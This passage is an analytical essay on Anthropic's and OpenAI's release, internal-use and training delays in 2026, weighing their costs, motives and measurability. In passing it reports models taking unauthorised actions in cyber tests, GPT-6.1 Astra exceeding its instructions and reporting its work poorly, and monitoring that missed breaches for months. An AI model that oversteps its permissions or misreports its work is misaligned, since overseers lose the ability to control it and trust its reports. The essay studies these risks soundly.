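Amodei's essay of 30 November describes four separate measures, and some coverage combined them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic was delaying its latest model's public release and limiting employees' use of it, and that this gave researchers six more weeks to work on safeguards. But the essay passages quoted later in the article describe the release pause and the limits on internal use separately. The six weeks concerned a model that Anthropic had not begun to train, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

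| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers fell short of the standard that more capable models require |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | During further testing | Monitoring and controls needed strengthening |
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the weights and better alignment |
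| Use of each new frontier model to build more capable ones | 14 days after training | To guard against AI improving itself without human involvement |

Anthropic plans to start pretraining a new model in January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, so that model is probably months from release. The finished models whose release Anthropic paused have no release date. Someone who read only the combined version might instead expect Anthropic to release a dangerous new model in January.

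Pausing general release reduces misuse by the public, while limiting internal use reduces the damage a model could do inside the company. Only the training delay postpones theft, misuse and loss of control together, because the model does not yet exist. Anthropic planned to use the time to set up more secure computing clusters. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that it also planned to move more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects.

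Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the training delay. By contrast, Fortune reported that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer after its models had taken unauthorised actions in cyber tests. The training delay seems to go beyond Anthropic's written policy, which commits the company to delay only in narrower circumstances. Amodei still considers halting AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

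The 14-day wait addresses a different problem, that each new model can help build the next. WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the increase due to AI itself. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though staff may still use it for safety, security and alignment work. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

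The 14-day wait would slow research only slightly. If a new model makes researchers 20% faster than the old one, the work they do during the wait would have taken about 11.7 days with the new model, so the company loses a little over two days. It would lose 10 days with a 60-day wait and 15 with a 90-day wait. The wait's main benefit is therefore giving testers time to find a hidden fault before the model influences its successor, and two weeks is short for that. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect some of the summer's breaches for up to three months.

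### Objections to delay

The most immediate objection to delay is that it takes tools away from defenders. The June suspension is the best example, because the order took Mythos 5, a model meant for defensive work, away from every partner for two weeks. The problem is milder with Fable 5 and Astra, which defenders can use, although the classifiers block some of their work. Mythos Preview is a weaker example because Anthropic withheld it from the public to give selected defenders a head start, though a small hospital or volunteer project outside the programme had to wait. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra took nothing away from defenders who already had GPT-6 Astra.

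Delay also costs money, though the amounts are hard to establish. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so limiting Astra's best cyber features to a handful of testers presumably cost it money. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its November measures, but the rise is poor evidence of whether investors minded them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal newsletter, points out that an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed in October.

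A third worry is that a careful developer loses its lead. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI's quick progress with GPT-5.5 supports his claim. But The Next Web reported that Fable 5 topped every major benchmark when it came out in June, so Anthropic still ranked first among public models after the four-month delay.

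A company that withholds a model can keep using it for research, as Anthropic does with Model 2, and may lose customers without falling behind technically. The training delay puts the technical lead at greater risk. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers. A single delay of this length wouldn't be enough for China to overtake the United States, which critics of a slowdown argue restrictions could allow.

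Sceptics also suspect that the delays are advertising. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that Anthropic's warnings help build investors' confidence in its safety work, and that the testing rules the company favours would burden smaller competitors more. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the day training starts. Its author still believes the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators from METR and other organisations now have employee-like access at Anthropic, so they could check the dates and, if the company let them, report what they found.

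Of these cases, Mythos Preview looks most like advertising, since calling a model "too powerful to release" is also a boast about it. But AISI's tests confirmed that the model was unusually good at hacking, so the boast was at least partly true. GPT-6.1 Astra looks much less like advertising, because few companies promote a product by admitting that it exceeds its instructions and reports its work poorly. The June suspension wasn't advertising, because Anthropic didn't choose it. A delay can serve a company's interests and still reduce risk, so an assessor learns more by asking what changed during the delay than by guessing at motives.

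Some critics think the delays are far too short. Amodei holds that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that good choices can make them very small. Replying in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers the standard Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate" for the much more powerful systems it is racing to build. The releases so far can't settle that disagreement, because it concerns models that don't exist yet.

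### Why no case has a control group

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a developer had made a different release decision, so the absence of a catastrophe after a delay doesn't show that the delay prevented one. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers might have done great damage, or they might have gone back to their old tools after the classifiers blocked them.

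GPT-5.5 is the closest comparison to Mythos Preview because it had similar cyber abilities but was widely available by June, while Mythos Preview was not. But the two models had different developers, safeguards and users. GPT-5.5 also reduced any benefit of restricting Mythos Preview, since attackers who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards no longer needed Anthropic's model. This spillover makes the effects of restricted and wide release look alike.

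More cases wouldn't help much if assessors only counted catastrophes. The first example used invented yearly risks of 0.1% for a model offered to a few security firms and 0.5% for one offered to all subscribers. To tell these risks apart with the confidence medical researchers usually want, an assessor would need to observe about 3,000 models of each kind for a year.

Smaller outcomes are easier to compare. Anthropic could have chosen the Glasswing partners at random from a longer list of qualified organisations, then compared how quickly the partners and the other organisations repaired their software. OpenAI could offer a new safeguard to a random share of users and count how much misuse its investigators find among users with and without it. Such trials would show whether a delay gave people time to repair their software or whether a safeguard blocked more requests, but an assessor would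 still have to estimate how many attacks the delay or safeguard prevented.
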